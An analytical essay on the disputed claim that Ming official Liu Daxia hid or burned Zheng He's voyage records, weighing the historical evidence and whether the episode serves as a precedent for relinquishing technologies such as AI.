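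### What survives

Three men who sailed with the fleets left books. Ma Huan, a Muslim interpreter who went on three of the voyages, described the ports' products, laws, religions and customs. Fei Xin wrote a shorter account. Gong Zhen, Zheng He's secretary, borrowed heavily from Ma but also copied three of the imperial edicts that authorised the commanders to draw supplies, as Siu notes. A later writer, Zhu Yunming, preserved a dated itinerary of the seventh voyage. Finlay used it to calculate that the fleet averaged about 69 miles a day.

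Zheng He and his colleagues also put up inscriptions before the last voyage, at Liujiagang near the mouth of the Yangzi and at Changle in Fujian. These proved more reliable than the official chronicle. According to Hui, the historian Zheng Hesheng found the Liujiagang text in a Ming anthology in 1935 and used it to correct the dates of the voyages. Outside China, a stone in Sri Lanka bears texts in Chinese, Tamil and Persian, and several Arabic and Persian chronicles mention the fleets' visits. Zheng Hesheng and his son Zheng Yijun eventually compiled almost two million characters of source material.

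Chan finds that the gaps are mostly in the records of costs, supplies, shipbuilding and cargo. The routes, which Liu is supposed to have hidden, are fairly well documented. So even if the story is true, it doesn't explain most of what historians are missing.

### Other explanations for the missing files

Chan's explanation, that the eunuchs kept their papers inside the palace, fits this pattern well, because supplies and cargo were the parts of the business they guarded most closely. Hui disagrees about the ministries and reads the story as a sign that the government had sorted the voyage records sensibly, with the routes at the Ministry of War because they concerned defence, and was still looking after them in 1473. But this assumes that the incident happened, which is the point in dispute.

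Hui is more convincing on the official chronicles. The compilers finished the Veritable Records of the Yongle and Hongxi reigns in 1430 and those of the Xuande reign in 1438, so nothing Liu did in the 1470s can explain why they wrote so little about the voyages. Hui thinks they kept their account short on purpose. The dynasty's founder had left his descendants a list of countries they were not to attack, including Java and Sumatra, and the Yongle emperor had justified seizing the throne by claiming to defend the founder's instructions. This made it awkward to celebrate the armed fleets he sent to those waters. It was also awkward that his son had won praise for stopping them. In a 2026 interview with the historian Zou Zhenhuan, Sixth Tone likewise attributes the thin official record to the court historians' low opinion of the voyages, and does not mention Liu.

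In 2005 Pan Qun of Nanjing University proposed another explanation for the loss, that the Qing compilers threw out their raw materials after publishing the *History of Ming* in 1739. Shi finds this possible but unsupported, and doubts that the compilers had much to throw away, since their dates for the voyages disagree with the inscriptions. His two examples, a voyage dated to 1408 and a mission to Palembang in 1424, both appear among the entries from the Veritable Records that Hui reprints. The compilers seem to have followed that chronicle, as one would expect if they had no voyage files to check it against.

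Shi himself blames war for the loss of the records. Rebels took Beijing in 1644, and the Manchus followed within weeks. The remnants of the Ming government retreated south from Nanjing, and he doubts that anyone fleeing an army stopped to save old shipping papers. In the twentieth century, foreign occupation, revolution, civil war, damp, insects and theft thinned the archives again. Shi can't trace any voyage file through these events, so his explanation remains a guess, though a reasonable one.

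Shi guesses that most of the voyage files stayed in Nanjing, the fleet's base, when the court moved to Beijing. If so, a clerk in the 1470s could have searched the ministry's storehouse in Beijing for three days and found nothing, even if nobody had hidden them.

### How likely each claim is

The inquiry probably happened, though the odds are not much better than even. Wan's entry dates it to a particular month, and Fu An's request shows that people at court were considering the idea. Siu (2023) accepts that the Chenghua emperor meant to relaunch the voyages and that his officials blocked him. The main reason for doubt is that Shi found no trace of the inquiry in the emperor's Veritable Records.

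Liu may have hidden the voyage files, but it is more likely that he did not. If the Vietnam story is right, he was capable of it. But the claim rests on one anecdote from about 1530 and later accounts derived from it, and if the ministry simply shelved the emperor's order, nobody would have needed to hide the files.

The burning is very unlikely. It rests on Gu's one late sentence, against older versions in which Liu only hides the files.

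## The story as an example of giving up a technology

Most writers who draw a lesson from the end of the Ming voyages warn of what a country loses when it turns away from trade or invention. Few mention the voyage files, and two well-known collections of cases where people held back from a technology do not list the Ming fleet.

### Who cites the case, and for what

In *The Great Escape*, the economist Angus Deaton writes that China's emperors, worried about the power of merchants, banned ocean voyages in 1430, so that Zheng He's explorations were "an end, not a beginning". The date can't be right, because the Xuande emperor ordered the seventh voyage that June. *500 years ago, China destroyed its world-dominating navy*, a column in The Independent about Brexit and Donald Trump's trade policy, quotes Deaton. The columnist adds that the government destroyed Zheng He's records in the 1470s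 so that nobody could repeat the expeditions.

Another economist, Douglas Irwin, draws a similar lesson in *Free Trade Under Fire*. The passage, which Cafe Hayek (2018) reprints, mentions a 1371 ban on unlicensed foreign trade and a 1436 ban on building seagoing ships, but it does not mention the records of the voyages.

A 2023 essay on the website HumanProgress applies the warning to AI, in response to an open letter that called for a pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4. The essay says that the Ming government burned Zheng He's fleet, probably because it feared foreigners and a rising merchant class, and that an AI pause could likewise set the United States back by decades. The essay doesn't mention the files either. It also treats the end of the fleet as part of the ban on private seafaring, although the ban was more than thirty years old when the first fleet sailed and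 remained in place during the decades when the court sent out its own enormous fleets.

People who want to slow a technology down use history differently, to look for evidence that this can be done. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy argued that relinquishment was the only realistic protection against some future technologies, including AI. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, looked for evidence that relinquishment can work. *Paths Untaken* (2022), his essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog, gives about twenty examples, including nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet and the Tokugawa shogunate's 250-year ban on firearms in Japan. The Ming fleet is not among them, perhaps for lack of space, since Maas said in online comments that his full working list had about 160 candidates.

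The research group AI Impacts keeps a similar list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. It has investigated geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and it names about a dozen other possible cases. The Ming fleet is missing here too, and would fit badly because the main list covers people who gave up a large benefit because of harms that would not soon fall on themselves, such as risks to distant strangers. The Ming officials were largely defending their own control of the treasury. In Maas's scheme, the fleet would fit better beside the Indian nuclear weapons programme, which he says bureaucratic infighting delayed.

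Very few texts cite the destruction of the records as a reason the voyages never resumed. Apart from the newspaper column, *Chinese Technological Stagnation*, on the AI-themed reference site You On AI Field Guide, does so, but it dates the destruction to the end of the voyages, some forty years before Liu could have had access to the records. Another is a Chinese essay by Li Weiping for the 600th anniversary of the first voyage. Li claims that the Yongle emperor had the ship plans and navigation papers burned to prevent imitation, and that nobody in China dared to hide a copy. Shi asks how the emperor's grandson could then have sent out the seventh voyage. The clearest claim about Liu is still Yang Xi's 1983 statement that the burning ended any chance of reviving the voyages under the Ming.

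### The argument in four steps

Yang was explaining a historical event. To turn his claim into a precedent for relinquishment, someone would have to argue as follows:

1. Liu destroyed the voyage files.
2. The files contained something that a revival needed.
3. Losing them prevented a revival.
4. Therefore a state, or even one official, can make the abandonment of a technology permanent by suppressing the knowledge behind it.

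The historians' evidence makes the burning very unlikely, and a possible link to a novel is another reason to distrust Gu Qiyuan, the Ming author who reported it. Witt (2015) summarises a 1961 paper in which Jung-pang Lo noticed that Gu's book and *Xiyang ji*, a novel about the voyages, give the same wrong name for Bengal and the same ship dimensions. Lo suggested that Gu had copied them from the novel. If so, Gu did not carefully separate fact from fiction when he wrote about the fleet.

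The logs could also have been lost without anyone deliberately getting rid of them. *中国帆船の航海記録* (1999), a Japanese study of Chinese sailing records, notes that historians have trouble reconstructing the voyages of Chinese sailing ships in general because the ships' logs have not survived.

But suppose that Liu did burn everything the ministry had. The rest of the argument still has to work.

### What the files held and what people knew without them

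In the early versions of the story, the emperor asks only for sailing routes. Shi points out that an expedition's full papers would also have included charts, ships' certificates, crew lists, cargo lists and sailing orders. The Ministry of War probably had musters too, since the eunuch in the Vietnam story wants the number of troops mobilised, and it may have had some accounts of money and grain.

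Anyone planning an eighth voyage could have used papers like these to work out how much rice to load for 27,000 men, or when to leave port to catch the monsoon. They would have been much less useful to a shipbuilder. The Longjiang yard in Nanjing, which built many of the treasure ships, was under the Ministry of Works rather than the Ministry of War, at least by the 1550s. Military garrisons built ships too, so the Ministry of War may have had some building accounts, but there is no sign that the emperor asked for ship designs or that Liu hid any.

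There may not have been many designs on paper to burn. According to *Ming Dynasty Shipbuilding Technology From the Chronicle of Longjiang Shipyard* (Tian, 2024), craftsmen held the core techniques and taught them in person. Li Zhaoxiang, a former director of the Longjiang yard, completed the yard's treatise in 1553, about eighty years after the supposed burning. Tian sees the treatise as a turn from this craft tradition towards written theory.

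The treatise also shows how much the yard had changed. Tian's table lists 24 types of vessel, and the longest with a recorded measurement is a warship of just under nine *zhang*, or less than 30 metres. Zheng He's official biography gives the length of the treasure ships as 44 *zhang*. Many scholars think that figure is far too high, but even the more cautious estimate that Witt summarises, 60 to 76 metres, is at least twice the length of the warship. The table also lists a "sea ship" but gives no dimensions for it, so a builder in 1553 could not have used this book to make a treasure ship.

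Some knowledge probably did disappear. Tian writes that from the middle of the dynasty the yard had fewer craftsmen and gradually lost its techniques. One would expect this loss when nobody orders a certain kind of ship for a century, and it would have happened even if Liu's files had survived.

The decline was also uneven. *Fir and Empire*, a history of China's timber economy, traces it through the shipyards' budgets. The court cut Longjiang's building quotas in 1428, before the last voyage sailed, and by the middle of the century the navy had shrunk to half its former strength or less. But in the 1460s the court revived a yard at Weihe in Shandong as its main builder of seagoing transports, and kept it open until 1523. When the Chenghua emperor supposedly asked for the routes, his government was still building seagoing ships, though not treasure ships.

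The shortage of affordable timber was more serious. Between 1462 and the 1480s, the cost of building a ship at Qingjiang, the main yard for grain transports, doubled, largely because timber prices rose, but the taxes that paid for the ships were fixed. Planners of a new treasure fleet would have faced this problem with or without the old files.

Earlier and later governments acquired unfamiliar ships by hiring people and copying existing vessels. The Mongols had little need of a navy before 1259. *Fir and Empire* recounts that they then captured hundreds of seagoing ships from the Song dynasty, recruited Song sailors and pirate chiefs, and used one undamaged warship as the model for a hundred more. This way of building a navy had its limits. In 1281 the Mongols sent about 4,000 ships against Japan, and many of the hastily built ones handled badly away from their home waters.

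The Ming also gave up a technology on a much smaller scale, a type of galley they began building in the 1520s. *The Wugongchuan (Centipede Ships) and the Portuguese* (Ptak, 2003) reconstructs how officials in Guangdong learned to make Portuguese guns, and probably galleys, from two Chinese men who had spent years with the Portuguese. The guns helped defeat the Portuguese in 1522. In 1525 the court had a ship's carpenter and three other specialists sent from Guangdong to Nanjing to build a galley. A Portuguese prisoner reported that the first two galleys built in Guangzhou were lopsided and wasted a lot of wood, though Ptak suspects him of playing down Chinese successes. Nanjing stopped building the galleys in 1534, when officials argued that an ordinary warship with oars would do as well.

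As for navigation, Chinese merchants had been prominent in the trade with Southeast Asia since the eleventh century, and they kept sailing there after the state fleets stopped. Global Trade Magazine's *Why China Didn't Rule the Waves* (2016) describes private traders as more active than ever on those routes after 1433, although they stayed east of present-day Singapore. Farther west, Arabs, Persians and Indians had crossed the Indian Ocean for centuries. Vasco da Gama took on a pilot in East Africa before reaching Calicut in 1498, and a Chinese commander could have hired one at Malacca.

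Merchants could not supply experience of running a state fleet with tens of thousands of men aboard. The musters and accounts would have helped with this, which is the best argument that the files mattered. But the Yongle emperor had no files from earlier treasure voyages when he began. He ordered 561 ships in 1403 and 1,180 more in a single edict of 1405, and the first fleet left that year. Without the files, an emperor with the same money and determination would have lost some time and made some avoidable mistakes.

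### Whether losing the files prevented a revival

Neither Yan Congjian nor Wan Sitong describes an emperor who wanted to send a fleet and found that he no longer could. In Yan's account, hiding the records only causes a delay.

Even a few days of delay can defeat a proposal that depends on a ruler's passing enthusiasm, especially if its opponents use those days to organise. If the scene Yan describes happened, Liu's trick may have helped the critics win. But it would have been obstruction by an official who expected to lose an open argument with the palace, and the next emperor could have tried again with different officials.

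The laws on shipping also suggest that people still knew how to build large ships, since a government has no reason to forbid ships that nobody can build. Irwin mentions the 1436 ban on building seagoing ships, and the Field Guide mentions a rule against ships with more than two masts. These laws also had many gaps. The court itself made an exception for the envoys from Bengal, and smugglers ignored the rules. The Japanese study has a section on ships that traded with Japan while the ban was in force.

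Private merchants kept the skills they could make money from, but they had commercial reasons for not copying the treasure ships. Timber was expensive, and a trader who sailed all the way to India risked waiting months for the wind to change. It made more sense to exchange porcelain and silk for Indian cotton at a port halfway. Global Trade Magazine reports that boatbuilding costs on the central coast rose roughly three times faster than rice prices up to the eighteenth century, and that Chinese shippers turned to yards in Southeast Asia, often run by relatives.

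### Forgetting how to make nuclear weapons

The best general argument that a society can lose a technology concerns nuclear weapons. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi proposed that these weapons could in a limited sense be "uninvented". They relied on a distinction, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store and copy. Tacit knowledge has not been put into this form, and perhaps cannot be, so documents alone will not pass it on.

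Their evidence included the development of the first atomic bomb. In a summary for The Independent, they say that the physicists expected the hard part to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner even advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

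If bomb design depends this much on practical judgment, the skill can fade when people stop practising it. MacKenzie and Spinardi, writing three years into an American moratorium on nuclear tests, expected the number of designers who had taken a weapon through testing to fall as people retired and died. Without successors trained by experience, a later generation would have the documents but would have to reinvent part of the skill. They qualified their claim because such reinvention would be possible.

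This kind of forgetting requires a long halt that covers much more than an archive. Ritchie (2023) develops this idea in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*. He argues that to make disarmament hard to reverse, a state would have to dismantle the materials, skills and institutions of its weapons complex together, change what the weapons mean to people, and set up new forms of governance.

The Ming officials of 1435 came closer to this than Liu did. They converted ships, dismissed the troops and abolished the command, and then the veterans grew old. A sailor who was twenty when the last fleet left Nanjing in 1431 would have been in his sixties by 1475. MacKenzie and Spinardi's theory therefore gives some support to the idea that China lost the ability to run such fleets. It gives very little to the idea that Liu caused the loss, because papers hold explicit knowledge, which is the easiest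 kind to copy and matters least on its own.

However, old records can become more valuable once the experienced people are dead, because a new team has nothing else to start from. If the court had revived the voyages in 1500, Liu's files might have saved it more trouble than they would have in 1475, though they still couldn't have replaced a trained fleet.

### A technology or a state programme

In the fifteenth century China gave up a programme of very large state expeditions, but it did not give up ocean-going ships. Over the following decades it let much of its navy run down. The sociologist Jack Goldstone has compared the scale of the voyages to the Apollo moon landings, and the two also ended in similar ways. The United States stopped sending people to the moon in 1972 without giving up rockets, and much of what it lost was an organisation and its experienced staff.

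This weakens the case both as a precedent and as a warning. A precedent for relinquishment requires a society that stopped using something it could have used, and Chinese merchants never stopped using ships. Deaton, Irwin and HumanProgress say Europe overtook China partly because the voyages ended or because China restricted shipping. But they would need to show that more treasure voyages would have produced growth that private trade did not. China built the fleets for diplomacy and imperial power, and *Fir and Empire* calls it "positively misleading" to compare them with Europe's age of discovery.

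European ships reached India 65 years after the last treasure fleet came home, and by the early 1520s the Portuguese were fighting Ming forces off Guangdong. China's withdrawal did not stop others from developing ships and guns, but China could still respond, and Ming officials copied the guns within a few years. A state can give up a technology on its own for as long as no one else exploits its absence. Distance and luck, rather than anything Liu did with the files, gave the Ming that freedom in the Indian Ocean for two generations.

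### How far the case applies to AI

Liu's supposed method would be close to useless against AI. He had to deal with one storehouse and perhaps one set of papers. A trained AI model is a computer file that its owner can copy exactly, researchers around the world have read the same published papers, and rival companies in several countries build similar systems. The practical skill needed to train a large model might be easier to lose, because papers don't fully convey it. But thousands of people use that skill every day, and it would fade only if nearly all of them stopped for years.

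The earlier dismantling of the fleet is a better comparison than the lost files, and it shows how favourable conditions were for the Ming officials. Maas's survey lists features that seem to have helped states give up technologies on their own: a long and uncertain wait for any payoff with no profitable uses in the meantime, control by a single institution, and public dislike. He finds these weaker or absent in AI. The Ming court alone controlled the treasure fleet, private merchants had no profitable use for ships of that size, and no competitor was ready to take over when the officials won their argument at court.

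In *No True Scotland* (2026), Maas argues for admitting all historical cases as evidence and then weighing each one, though he accepts that recent cases usually teach more. One could object that a fifteenth-century empire is too remote to teach us anything about modern technology. In the version of this objection that Maas finds most interesting, the industrial revolution changed how technology develops, because market competition now pushes it along paths that earlier rulers could ignore. He replies that premodern societies also innovated, and that historians still disagree about what caused industrialisation, so nobody can say with confidence which earlier cases are irrelevant.

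That seems right as a rule for choosing what to study, but the objection is strong when judging the Ming fleet as a precedent. Officials could end the voyages by persuading or outlasting one emperor, whereas stopping AI would mean holding back companies and governments that each expect to gain if the others stop first.
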